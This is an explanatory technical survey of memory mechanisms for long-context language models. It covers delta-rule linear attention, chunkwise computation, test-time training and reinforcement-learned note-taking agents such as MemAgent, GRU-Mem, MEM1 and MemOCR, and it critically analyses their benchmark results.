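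$$S \;\leftarrow\; S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top \;=\; S\,(I - \beta\,k k^\top) + \beta\,v k^\top.$$

The arrow means the result replaces the old $S$. The number $\beta$, which can change from token to token, sets how much of the difference to correct. When the key has length 1 and $\beta = 1$, the layer removes everything stored in the key's direction and then writes the new value.

In the example, the first write gives $S = (1, 0)$ as before. The memory then returns 0.6 for the second key, so the layer adds only the missing 1.4:

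$$S = (1,\,0) + 1.4\cdot(0.6,\,0.8) = (1.84,\;1.12).$$

The second key now returns exactly 2. The first returns 1.84, which is better than 2.2 but still far from 1, because the correction of 1.4, multiplied by the overlap of 0.6, added 0.84 to its result. The delta rule thus prevents older items from distorting the one being written, but each new write still changes what is returned for older items whose keys overlap with the new key.

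The matrix is large enough to store both items exactly, because $S = (1, 1.75)$ returns 1 for the first key and 2 for the second. The error comes entirely from the update, which no longer has access to the first key when the second arrives. Alternating between the two items repeatedly would bring the delta rule ever closer to this matrix, but a model that reads a text once cannot do this. Recursive least squares, a standard method in statistics, finds the matrix in a single pass by keeping a second matrix that records which key directions are already in use. This second matrix requires extra memory and must also be updated.

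The delta rule works best when a key is reused. If the layer stores 1 and then 2 under the key $(1, 0)$, additive storage returns 3 and the delta rule returns 2. ARMT uses a version of the delta rule. Rodkin and colleagues tested it on this case by assigning new values to old keys and asking for the latest value. After training with 50 pairs, ARMT answered accurately after 500. It needed a correction to the running sum of keys $z$, because erasing a value from the matrix left its key in the sum. Without the correction, the model lost its memory after hundreds of rewrites.

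Repetition also makes the additive matrix grow without limit. If a text repeats the same sentence a thousand times, additive storage without decay adds the same products a thousand times, and reads become a thousand times too large. The delta rule adds nothing once the memory returns the right value.

Multiplying $S$ by $I - \beta k k^\top$ scales whatever the matrix holds in the direction of $k$ by $1 - \beta$. If $\beta$ is allowed to exceed 1, this factor can be negative, and at $\beta = 2$ it is $-1$, so the content changes sign but keeps its size. A model can use this sign change to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of some symbol, which it cannot do by shrinking the content alone.

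### The chunkwise algorithm

Applying these formulas directly takes one step per token, and each step changes a whole matrix. GPUs are bad at this but very good at multiplying large matrices, so the *chunkwise algorithm* rearranges the calculation to use such multiplications.

Take a chunk of $C$ tokens and let $S_0$ be the state when it begins. With additive storage, the state after token $t$ of the chunk is $S_0$ plus everything written since, so

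$$o_t = S_0 q_t + \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_t),$$

where the sum covers only tokens in the chunk. The first term reads the old state. The second is attention within the chunk, token against token, without the exponentials. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the chunk's queries, keys and values as rows, the whole chunk takes two lines:

$$O = Q S_0^\top + (QK^\top \odot L)\,V, \qquad S_C = S_0 + V^\top K.$$

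The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above, which stops tokens from reading later ones. A language model needs this mask, but the formula printed by Sun and colleagues doesn't show one and adds the whole chunk to the state before any token reads it. Decay gates change only the weights. The entry of $L$ in row $t$ and column $i$, for $i \le t$, becomes the product of the gates after token $i$ through token $t$, and the old state is multiplied by the product of the gates from the start of the chunk through token $t$.

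For vectors of length $d$, reading the old state and updating it take $Cd^2$ multiplications each. Comparing the tokens and combining their values take another $C^2d$ each. Over $N/C$ chunks, the total is

$$\frac{N}{C}\,(2Cd^2 + 2C^2d) = 2Nd^2 + 2NCd.$$

Both terms are proportional to $N$. With $d = C = 128$, the total is about 65,000 multiplications per token per head. Full attention over 100,000 tokens needs 12.8 million on average, or 195 times as many. Processing one token at a time would take about half as much arithmetic as the chunkwise algorithm, but it needs 128 times as many consecutive steps, each too small to keep a GPU busy.

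The delta rule is harder to rearrange, because what a token writes depends on what the memory returned just before. Call the corrected value $u_t = \beta_t(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)$, so that each write adds $u_t k_t^\top$. Substituting for $S_{t-1}$ gives

$$u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - S_0k_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i\cdot k_t)\Big).$$

Each corrected value depends only on earlier ones, so the chunk gives a triangular system of equations that the GPU can solve with a few matrix operations. In the example, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 2 - 0.6 = 1.4$, as before. The layer then applies the two-line formula with the corrected values in place of $V$. Correcting the values adds about 60% to the arithmetic when $d = C$, but the cost is still linear.

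The chunk length here affects only speed. A model gives the same output with chunks of 64 or 256 tokens, apart from rounding, whereas MemAgent writes different notes if its chunks change. Another advantage over RMT is that a linear-attention layer can compute the keys and values for every chunk at once, since they don't depend on the layer's own state. RMT cannot start on a chunk until the entire network has processed the previous one. Sun and colleagues used the linear form to train a one-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with texts of up to about a million tokens. They processed each text piece by piece, so the GPU memory they needed hardly changed with its length.

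### How current models update their matrices

Most of these models combine the same few components. In the table, $\gamma_t$ is a single decay factor and $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with one decay factor for each entry of the key.

| Model | New state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S + v k^\top$ |
| Mamba-2 | $\gamma_t S + v k^\top$ |
| GLA, RWKV-6 | $S D_t + v k^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $S(I - \beta_t k k^\top) + \beta_t v k^\top$ |
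| Gated DeltaNet | $\gamma_t S(I - \beta_t k k^\top) + \beta_t v k^\top$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S D_t(I - \beta_t k k^\top) + \beta_t v k^\top$ |
| KronLSTM | $S D_t - \beta_t (v^\top S D_t k)\,v k^\top + c_t v k^\top$ |

Gated DeltaNet adds decay to the delta rule. The delta rule replaces what is stored under one key, while decay clears the whole matrix, for instance when the subject changes. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate decay rate for each entry of the key. Gated DeltaNet-2 (2026) also sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately.

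KronLSTM, which Hartl and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the correction. The delta rule removes everything the memory returns for a key, whereas KronLSTM measures only how strongly the memory already links this key to this value, the single number $v^\top S k$, and adjusts that. The argument for this change is that a new key-value pair disturbs an older one only if both the keys and the values overlap.

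Whether that is an improvement depends on what counts as disturbance, as the earlier example shows when its values are vectors. Suppose the memory holds the value $(1, 0)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and the layer stores $(0, 1)$ under $(0.6, 0.8)$, with no decay and all gates at 1. Under the delta rule, the new key returns exactly $(0, 1)$ and the old one returns $(0.64, 0.6)$. Under KronLSTM, the new key returns $(0.6, 1)$ and the old one returns $(1, 0.6)$. KronLSTM preserves the old value at full strength, but the old key still returns 0.6 of the new value, as it does under the delta rule, and the new key now also returns 0.6 of the old value. This result is the same as plain additive storage, because the two values are at right angles and there is nothing to correct. KronLSTM can work well here only if later layers can separate the mixed values.

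The experiments fit this account fairly well. Hartl and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, in texts of 8,000 tokens, and gave them RULER's needle tests. The scores below are percentages at 8,000 tokens for models without attention layers. Mamba-3 is a 2026 successor to Mamba-2, and mLSTM is a gated additive model from the same group as KronLSTM.

| Model | Repeated filler | Natural text | Natural text, longer needle |
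|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 45.6 | 13.0 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.0 | 35.4 | 11.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 5.4 |
| mLSTM | 41.6 | 49.4 | 2.4 |
| KronLSTM | 29.4 | 60.4 | 20.4 |

The delta rule is almost perfect on repeated filler, where the same keys keep recurring and it has nothing new to write. KronLSTM does worst there. Hartl and colleagues attribute this to leftovers that accumulate under recurring keys, as one would expect from a rule that lets one key hold several values and returns their sum. KronLSTM leads on natural text and on the average of six short language tasks, where it scores 59.7% against 58.1% for Kimi Delta Attention. At 16,000 tokens, twice the training length, its natural-text score drops to 16.0%, slightly below Gated DeltaNet's 17.8%. The better update rule delays the loss of distant items.

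These models are small by current standards and come from the group that invented KronLSTM, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. The contrast between the two kinds of text is more informative, because it shows that a needle test with repeated filler can make a matrix memory look nearly perfect when it would lose more than half the needles in ordinary prose.

The same experiments included another case of a model failing to use its memory. When some layers could attend directly to the last 2,048 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's score on repeated filler fell from 100% to 52% at 4,000 tokens, and from 99% to 13% at 16,000. The lower scores are close to the share of the text that the attention window covers. The model had apparently learned to rely on the window and not to look further back, although its matrix could have held the needle.

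### States that are small networks

The delta rule trains the memory matrix $S$ by gradient descent. The squared error in what the memory returns for a key $k$ with value $v$ is $\ell(S) = \tfrac12\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2$. Its gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is $(Sk - v)k^\top$, and subtracting $\beta$ times this gradient from $S$ gives the delta rule. The matrix is therefore a small linear model that trains on the text while the large model reads it, with keys as inputs and values as the correct outputs.

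*Test-time training* (TTT) follows this idea further and replaces the matrix with a small neural network $f_W$, whose weights $W$ are the memory:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\, \tfrac12\lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad o_t = f_{W_t}(q_t).$$

The model stores a token by taking a gradient step, and reads from memory by running the query through the small network. For every new text, $W$ resets to the same starting values. Ordinary training sets these values and the projections that turn tokens into keys, values and queries, and both stay fixed while the model processes a text. Metalearned Neural Memory, a 2019 design by Munkhdalai and colleagues, already worked in much the same way.

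A matrix can only return a linear function of the key, so 1.2 times a key always returns 1.2 times the value. A network with a hidden layer can treat similar keys differently, which should help with interference. But it needs more memory and computation, since a network with one hidden layer four times as wide as its input has eight times as many weights as a square matrix. The chunkwise algorithm also no longer works exactly, because each gradient is a nonlinear function of the current weights. The usual solution is to compute the gradients for a group of tokens from the same starting weights and apply them together.

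This shortcut changes what the memory stores. For a linear memory that starts at zero, the gradient for each item is $-v k^\top$. In the earlier example, applying both gradients at once with a step size of 1 gives $(2.2, 1.6)$, the same result as additive storage, with the same interference. Updating on one item at a time gives the delta rule's $(1.84, 1.12)$. Larger groups make better use of the GPU but lose some of the benefit of correcting errors along the way.

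*Titans* (2025), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, adds momentum and decay to the gradient steps:

$$G_t = \eta_t G_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla\ell(W_{t-1};\,k_t, v_t), \qquad W_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,W_{t-1} + G_t.$$

$G_t$ carries over part of the previous step, so a passage that the memory predicts badly keeps influencing the weights for some tokens afterwards. The factor $1 - \alpha_t$ is a decay gate. If the network is a matrix and there is no momentum, the rule is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's. Titans uses this memory alongside attention over recent text. The Titans paper reports needle tests beyond two million tokens, though the tables above are a reason not to read too much into needle scores.

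*Absorber LLM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that TTT had only a modest advantage over Mamba, which has a simpler state, on multi-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset. With texts of 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, TTT answered 34.3% correctly and Mamba 31.5%. With 16,000 to 20,000 tokens, the scores were 28.4% and 27.6%. TTT took about 20 milliseconds per generated token and Mamba about 4, and neither slowed down as the text got longer. LLaMA2-7B, a full-attention model, slowed from 19 to 76 milliseconds per token before it ran out of memory beyond 8,000 tokens.

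In another of their tests, the models classified news articles after seeing many labelled examples. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, full attention scored 43.7%, TTT 29.7% and Mamba 26.2%. The dataset, AG News, has four categories, so guessing would give 25%. Mamba had learned almost nothing from the examples and TTT very little, which makes this a poor test of which memory is better. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting their own method and had no particular reason to tune the competing methods for their best performance.

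Their objection to TTT is more interesting than their scores. TTT trains the small network to return the right value for each key, and a memory can get better at this without helping the model with the text that follows. Their method, Absorber, aims at the later text directly. Let $X$ be a passage to absorb and $Y$ the text after it. Absorber adjusts the weights until the model processes $Y$ alone in the same way as the original model processes $X$ and $Y$ together:

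$$f_{W^*}(Y) \approx f_W(XY).$$

In the experiments $X$ had 1,024 tokens and $Y$ had 2,048. Absorber scored 35.5% on the longest news texts, about six points more than TTT. On the shortest MuSiQue texts it scored 33.8%, slightly below TTT, and it took about 30 milliseconds per token.

The objection is weaker for a TTT model trained from the start to predict text. That training adjusts the projections and starting weights to improve later predictions, so the model can learn to produce keys and values that are worth storing. The objection is stronger when someone adds such a memory to a finished model and trains it only to reproduce its input. Absorber is also limited, because it needs $Y$ before it can absorb $X$, and it keeps whatever from $X$ mattered for those 2,048 tokens. A detail that becomes relevant only much later provides no training signal for changing the weights.

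## Memory written as text and trained by reinforcement learning

A memory written as ordinary text needs no new architecture, because the note is part of the model's input. But training cannot pass gradients back through a note as it does through memory vectors, since a word can only be replaced by another word, not changed slightly. MemAgent, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in July 2025, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model reads the same text several times, taking notes each time, and training makes the notes that led to correct answers more likely.

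### How MemAgent reads a text

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and did not change their architecture. At each step, the model receives a fresh prompt containing the question, the current note and the next 5,000 tokens of the text, and it replaces the note with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens. After the last chunk, the model answers from a different prompt that contains only the question and the final note. Each prompt and its output fit in the window of about 8,000 tokens.

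MemAgent's steps are all the same length, so processing the 700th chunk is much like processing the third. Methods that extend a model's context window require it to relate words over distances it rarely saw in training, while MemAgent repeats a step it was trained on. But MemAgent rewrites its memory more times for a longer text, and each rewrite can lose a fact.

Nothing in the system copies the old note, so the model has to write a fact out again at every step to keep it in memory. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) points out that keeping old content therefore competes with adding new content each time.

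### The probability of a text, by way of its notes

A standard language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. Yu and colleagues show how this changes when the model sees earlier chunks only through a note. With $m_0$ empty, the probability of the text becomes

$$p(x_{1:N}) = \sum_{m_1,\dots,m_{K-1}} \;\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid m_{k-1}) \;\prod_{k=1}^{K-1} p(m_k \mid c_k, m_{k-1}).$$

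The first product is the probability of each chunk given the note before it, which the paper calls reading. The second is the probability of each new note given the chunk and the old note, which it calls writing. The sum runs over every series of notes the model might have written. (The paper also has a factor for a note after the last chunk, but no later chunk depends on that note.)

The formula holds for any model in which a chunk depends on earlier chunks only through the note. It states that assumption but gives no reason to think that a note of 1,024 tokens is enough. The sum also has too many terms to compute, because Qwen2.5's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens allows around $10^{5300}$ possible full-length notes.

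MemAgent's training doesn't use this formula, since its aim is to answer questions, not to predict the text. The corresponding probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

$$p(a \mid c_{1:K}, q) = \sum_{m_1,\dots,m_K} p(a \mid m_K, q)\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(m_k \mid c_k, m_{k-1}, q).$$

Training is meant to raise this probability for the correct answer. The sum is estimated by having the model write a few series of notes and checking which answers they lead to.

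### One reward for all the notes

For each training question the model makes 16 attempts at the whole text. It picks its words partly at random, so the notes differ between attempts. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Its *advantage* is the reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j.$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token written in the correct attempts and lowers it for tokens in the incorrect ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

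Every note in an attempt gets the same advantage as the final answer. This looks crude, but it follows from the objective. An attempt's probability is a product of the probabilities of its notes and its answer, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\Big(\nabla\log p(a \mid m_K, q) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\log p(m_k \mid c_k, m_{k-1}, q)\Big)\Big].$$

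The same $R$ multiplies every term. Subtracting the group's average makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average. (The full algorithm, an extension of an existing method called DAPO, also limits how far one training step can move the probabilities and penalises drift away from the original model.)

The estimate is still noisy. Suppose the model writes down the right fact from chunk 2, copies it until chunk 5, and then drops it. Training makes all these notes less likely, including the good ones. It also makes useless notes more likely when the attempt happens to succeed. These errors cancel out only over many attempts, and the more notes there are, the less information the final reward gives about each one. *InfoMem* (2026) criticises existing systems for relying on such sparse rewards and points out that few have trained the final memory directly on how useful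 it is for the answer.

The training texts were short. In the first stage, Yu and colleagues used 32,768 HotpotQA questions, each with 200 articles, or about 28,000 tokens, so the model wrote six notes per attempt. When scores stopped improving after roughly 400 training steps, the researchers switched to 2,560 examples of up to 60,000 tokens, which mixed the earlier material with harder questions about long documents. The model therefore never wrote more than about a dozen notes in a row during training, while the longest test requires around 700.

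### Results on longer texts

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on RULER-HQA. QwenLong-L1 is a larger model trained with reinforcement learning to reason over long texts, and the "1M" model has a context window of a million tokens.

| Model | 7,000 | 28,000 | 112,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14B | 80.5 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
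| MemAgent, 7B | 81.3 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.0 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 10.9 | 2.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 51.6 | 32.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 60.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | – |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 11.7 | – |

The 14B model's score falls by 9.4 points, or 12 questions out of 128, between the shortest text and the longest. Yu and colleagues describe this as a loss of less than 10%, which is true in percentage points, though it is 11.7% of the original score. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so if the two test sets were independent, the fall would be a little under twice its own standard error. The fall is probably real, because the 7B model's score falls by the same amount and both models' scores drift downwards from about 224,000 tokens, but its exact size is much less certain.

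Even so, the loss per update is small. If every update were equally likely to ruin an answer that would otherwise have been right, a fall from 80.5% to 71.1% over some 700 updates would mean a chance of about 1 in 5,600 per update.

The comparison with other models makes MemAgent look better than it should. Most of them accept at most 120,000 tokens, so they could not have seen the whole text in the columns from 448,000 tokens onwards. Only the 1M models could, and they did fail. The comparison models were also released in 2024 and 2025, so their failures are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

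The first column shows the other reason. A text of 7,000 tokens fits easily into Qwen2.5-7B's window, so the model doesn't need a memory, yet MemAgent beats it by 29 points. That gap must come mostly from MemAgent's training on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen2.5-7B or 14B that received the same training while reading the full text, so we can't separate the effects of training and memory at longer lengths. The evidence for the memory itself is that MemAgent's scores change little as the text grows.

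On the LongBench questions, where texts are short but dense, MemAgent-14B averages 51.0%, against 42.0% for the model it started from and 50.7% for QwenLong-L1-32B. On the three needle tests, it averages 98.2% at 512,000 tokens. It also improved on two summarisation tasks, but these were scored by recall, which favours longer summaries. Recall here is the share of the reference summary's words and phrases that appear in the output. On the summarisation task that uses government reports, the 7B model gained practically nothing (both scores were 19.3).

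Shi and colleagues, who built MemOCR, ran the released 7B model themselves and got 82.3%, 78.9% and 79.4% on HotpotQA questions at 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, close to the original scores. The model scored lower on three other question sets, but its average over all four fell only from 67.8% to 65.7% between the shortest and longest texts, so the stability isn't peculiar to HotpotQA.

### Removing the training, shortening the note and moving the evidence

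Yu and colleagues also ran the same procedure with the original Qwen models, which helps separate the effect of the loop from that of the training. On RULER-HQA, this worked better than giving those models the full text, but accuracy still fell substantially as texts got longer. On LongBench, it improved results only marginally or made them worse.

MemOCR reports a similar comparison. It takes notes in the same kind of loop but turns the last one into an image before answering. Without reinforcement learning, its 7B model scored 67.2% on HotpotQA at 10,000 tokens and 41.4% at 100,000. With training, it scored 84.8% and 78.3%. An untrained 72B model scored 78.1% and 60.2%. The much larger model therefore takes better notes at the start than the untrained 7B model, but it still loses a lot of accuracy over twenty chunks, more than the trained 7B model does.

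Above a few hundred tokens, the length of the note made little difference in these tests. A longer note combined with shorter chunks lowered the LongBench scores slightly. On the needle tests at 512,000 tokens, the 14B model scored between 97.7% and 99.5% with notes of 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 tokens. Shi and colleagues kept only the beginning of MemAgent's final note. At 10,000 tokens, average accuracy over their four question sets was 67.8% with the full note, 67.3% with its first 256 tokens, 50.7% with 64 and 31.6% with 16. Questions like these can be answered from a few sentences, so the results don't show that a 1,024-token note would be enough for a question that depends on fifty facts.

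Yu and colleagues also varied where the evidence appeared, which addresses the weakness of the *Big Stone Gap* example, where both facts arrived in the same chunk. They split the relevant articles into two groups and placed them at chosen points in texts of up to 448,000 tokens. The figures are average differences from random placement, in percentage points.

| Position of the two groups | 14B | 7B |
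|---|---|---|
| Start and 20% | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Start and end | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 40% and 60% | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| 80% and end | +0.7 | +1.0 |

With evidence at the start and the end, the model has to carry one fact through the entire text, which takes about 90 rewrites of the memory at the longest length tested. This should be the hardest arrangement, but scores were slightly higher than with random placement. The differences are probably noise, because random placement mixes all kinds of positions and should score between the best and worst fixed arrangements, yet the 7B model did worse with it than with any of the five. The test rules out a large effect of position up to 448,000 tokens, but it does not cover the longest texts, where most of the decline occurs.

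### What the training prepares the model for

The main test, RULER-HQA, is built like most of the training data, except that its questions come from HotpotQA's validation set. It is therefore a good test of whether the skill extends to longer texts, but a weak one for different kinds of text. Its texts are collections of unrelated encyclopedia articles, whereas in real documents a chapter depends on the one before, and most paragraphs in a contract have some bearing on most questions about it.

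The choice of training questions can greatly affect accuracy. When Shi and colleagues trained MemOCR on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 45.3% to 66.1%, but its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 67.2% to 53.9%. Training on HotpotQA improved both, to 61.8% on Natural Questions and 84.8% on HotpotQA. Training on questions that need only one fact seems to teach the model to write notes that are too narrow for questions that need two.

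MemAgent also receives the question at every step, which is why *Realize What Matters* (2026) classes its memory as task-specific. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) had MemAgent take its notes before it received the question. Its average score over 13 tests dropped from 48.3% to 29.6%. Its score dropped from 51.6% to 11.7% on HotpotQA, and from 55.4% to 7.6% on questions about long chat histories (LongMemEval).

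Hiding the question had a different effect on six tests where the text is a list of labelled examples and the question is a new item to label. It improved five of the six scores, in one case from 13% to 41%. When MemAgent is shown the new item while reading, it probably keeps the few examples that look similar and discards the rest, including the names of labels it needs. Seeing the question therefore helps only if the model can identify what is relevant to it.

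The comparison puts MemAgent at a disadvantage, because it had always seen the question during training, and it comes from a group with a competing system. But a drop of 40 points on HotpotQA is too large to ignore, and MemAgent's headline scores are not a reliable guide for anyone who wants to read a report once and ask about it later. The competing system is trained to answer several questions from one memory, and it sees them only after it has finished reading, which is closer to what a reusable memory would need.

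### GRU-Mem: leaving the note alone

MemAgent rewrites its note after every chunk, even though most chunks of a long text contain nothing relevant. Yu and colleagues traced a failure in which the note had filled up with irrelevant companies before the relevant one appeared. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a modified version of MemAgent called GRU-Mem, after the gated recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM.

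After each chunk, GRU-Mem's model reasons briefly and then writes three things: whether the chunk is useful (yes or no), a candidate for the new note, and whether to continue or stop. The first of these is the *update gate*. If $\hat m_k$ is the candidate,

$$m_k = \begin{cases}\hat m_k & \text{if the model wrote "yes"}\\ m_{k-1} & \text{if it wrote "no".}\end{cases}$$

In the second case the program keeps the old note exactly, so copying errors can't remove anything from it. The last item, the *exit gate*, ends reading if the model writes that it has enough information. The model then answers from the current note.

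A reward for the final answer alone doesn't teach the model to use these gates well, so Sheng and colleagues added others:

| Reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Format | 1 if the program can parse every step, otherwise 0 |
| Exit | 0 at the chunk with the last piece of evidence, −0.75 if earlier, −0.5 if later |
| Update, for each chunk | 1 if the yes or no is right, −1 if it is wrong |

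The first three add up to a single reward for the whole attempt. A correct answer after stopping too early gets 1.25, and a wrong answer after stopping at exactly the right place gets 1, so being right still counts for more than stopping on time. The update reward belongs to a single step, and the training compares it with the average of the other attempts at the same step. The two advantages are then combined as

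$$A = 0.9\,A_{\text{attempt}} + 0.1\,A_{\text{step}}.$$

Without the second term, the model's decisions on chunks with no evidence became much worse, because it answered yes almost every time. This suggests that rewarding only the answer, as MemAgent does, does little to train a model to keep its note short.

The additional rewards require labels for which chunks contain evidence and which chunk contains the last of it. These labels are easy to get for the training data, because whoever hides the relevant articles knows where they are. Someone would have to label ordinary documents, whereas MemAgent needs only questions and answers. When a director's biography comes long before the article that names her, as in the earlier example, the model also loses reward for skipping the biography, even though nothing it has read so far shows that the biography is relevant. Such cases may teach it to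 store anything of roughly the right type. Sheng and colleagues also report that the extra rewards made training less stable and slower to converge.

### Accuracy and speed with gates

Sheng and colleagues trained MemAgent and GRU-Mem on the same data and compared them on ten tests, averaging the results over lengths from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. The table shows results from some of these tests, with the exit gate switched off.

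| Test | MemAgent 7B | GRU-Mem 7B | MemAgent 3B | GRU-Mem 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.1 | 75.6 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| SQuAD (single-fact questions) | 79.6 | 80.7 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| One needle among several, medium | 75.8 | 67.5 | 35.1 | 67.1 |
| One needle among several, hard | 96.0 | 93.5 | 44.4 | 91.4 |
| Several needles, one question each | 88.4 | 96.4 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| All values for one key | 81.7 | 95.2 | 36.3 | 59.5 |
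| Average of all ten tests | 88.8 | 89.9 | 67.6 | 79.5 |

With the 7B model, the update gate raises scores on five tests and lowers them on five, and the average rises by about one point. The clearest gains are on questions that require the model to collect several items, where irrelevant material in the note does the most harm. With the 3B model, eight tests improve and the average rises by 12 points. A weaker model presumably makes more mistakes when it rewrites a note, so it benefits more from skipping rewrites.

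The update gate also cut the average run time on HotpotQA from 463 seconds to 284. The saving seems to come mainly from shorter notes, because the prompt still requires the model to write out the old note when nothing has changed. In one test at 512,000 tokens, MemAgent's note quickly reached its limit of 1,024 tokens, while GRU-Mem's grew slowly.

Turning on the exit gate as well cut the HotpotQA time from 284 to 209 seconds, a 26% reduction. A much larger reduction isn't possible when the evidence is in random places. The later of two randomly placed facts is on average two-thirds of the way through the text, so even a perfect exit gate would avoid only a third of the reading.

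The gate saves more time when the evidence comes early, for instance because a search engine has already sorted the documents. With all the evidence in the first 20% of an 896,000-token text, GRU-Mem took 455 seconds and MemAgent took 1,692. GRU-Mem's accuracy was 78.1% and MemAgent's was 80.5%, a difference of three questions. Moving the evidence into the first 10% reduced GRU-Mem's time only to 406 seconds, although it had about half as much to read before it could stop. GRU-Mem stops at the right chunk in about 80% of cases in that test. The other cases may account for much of the remaining time, especially those where it misses the last piece of evidence and keeps reading.

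Stopping early can also improve accuracy. On the medium test with one needle among several, the exit gate raised the 7B model's score from 67.5% to 84.2%, probably because the model no longer read later chunks full of similar needles. But when the question asked about several needles, the exit gate lowered the score from 96.4% to 84.1%.

An exit gate cannot work for some questions. Suppose the task is to list *all* the magic numbers assigned to a certain word. After the model finds three, nothing in the text shows whether there is a fourth, so it has to read to the end. During training, a label marked the last piece of evidence, but the text itself has no such label. The same problem applies to counting how often something happens, finding the latest value of something that changes, and confirming that a contract never mentions a subject. Sheng and colleagues therefore turn the exit gate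 off for the "find all" test and report no score with it on. To decide whether to use the gate, a user would have to know in advance which kind of question they were asking.

MemDuet, a system from October 2026, marks many chunks as "skip" or "update" in parallel, judging them all against the same note. It then checks the chunks marked "update" in order, rewrites the note using the first one that passes, and judges the later chunks again against the new note. This lets the model reconsider a chunk that looked irrelevant before the note changed, which GRU-Mem doesn't allow.

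### MEM1: notes for a model that searches

MemAgent receives its text in a fixed order, whereas a model that searches the web chooses what to read next, and its context usually grows with every search. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), published a month before MemAgent, trains such a model to work from a single note that it rewrites at every turn. This note, called the *internal state*, contains the model's reasoning and the information to keep, and the model follows it with a search query or an answer. Once the model has used the search results to write the next state, the system deletes the old state, query and results. The reward again depends only on correct answers, with no bonus for short notes. On single questions about Wikipedia, the model trained by reinforcement learning answered 40.5% correctly, compared with 30.2% for a model trained on examples written by GPT-4o.

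Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B model on tasks combining two questions and tested it on up to 16 questions at once. The table shows the average number of correct answers per task and the largest number of tokens in the context.

| Questions per task | MEM1-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-14B, correct | MEM1-7B, peak tokens | Qwen2.5-14B, peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
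| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

The paper's headline result is that MEM1 does 3.5 times as well as a model twice its size on tasks with 16 questions. That is correct, but MEM1 averages only about 2 correct answers out of 16, compared with about 0.5 for the larger model. Going from 8 questions to 16 gave MEM1 only 0.1 more correct answers. Its memory may not be the only limit, since it had at most 20 turns, barely more than one search per question. The experiment does show that the context stays small on tasks eight times larger than those in training, and that performance levels off rather than collapsing.

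### MemOCR: a note with large and small print

In a written note, an important name takes up as many tokens as an equally long incidental detail. MemOCR lets the model give them different amounts of space. The model writes its note with headings, bold type and ordinary text, and after the last chunk a program renders the note as an image. The model then answers the question from this image.

An image uses one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. Text of length $L$ in a font of size $s$ covers an area proportional to $L s^2$, so doubling the font size quadruples the number of tokens. If the system shrinks the image to save tokens, the small print becomes illegible first and the headings last. During training, the model answers some questions from a normal image, some from one with a sixteenth of the pixels, and some about minor details in the small print. To do well on all three, it has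 to put the main evidence in headings without leaving out the rest.

On texts of 10,000 tokens, MemOCR averaged 62.2% with an image of only 16 tokens (112 by 112 pixels), while MemAgent averaged 31.6% with the first 16 tokens of its note. Cutting a note off is a poor way to shorten it, and when Shi and colleagues had a model summarise MemAgent's note instead, its score rose to 58.5%, which removed most of the difference. With the full 1,024 tokens of memory, MemOCR led by 6.8 points on texts of 10,000 tokens and by 0.9 points on texts of 100,000, but the 0.9-point lead was not statistically significant ($p = 0.34$).

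Some failures come from the layout. When asked which of two people had the wider range of professions, the model put their names in headings and their professions in small print, which was unreadable in the shrunken image. In another case, the note was so long that all of its text became too small to read.

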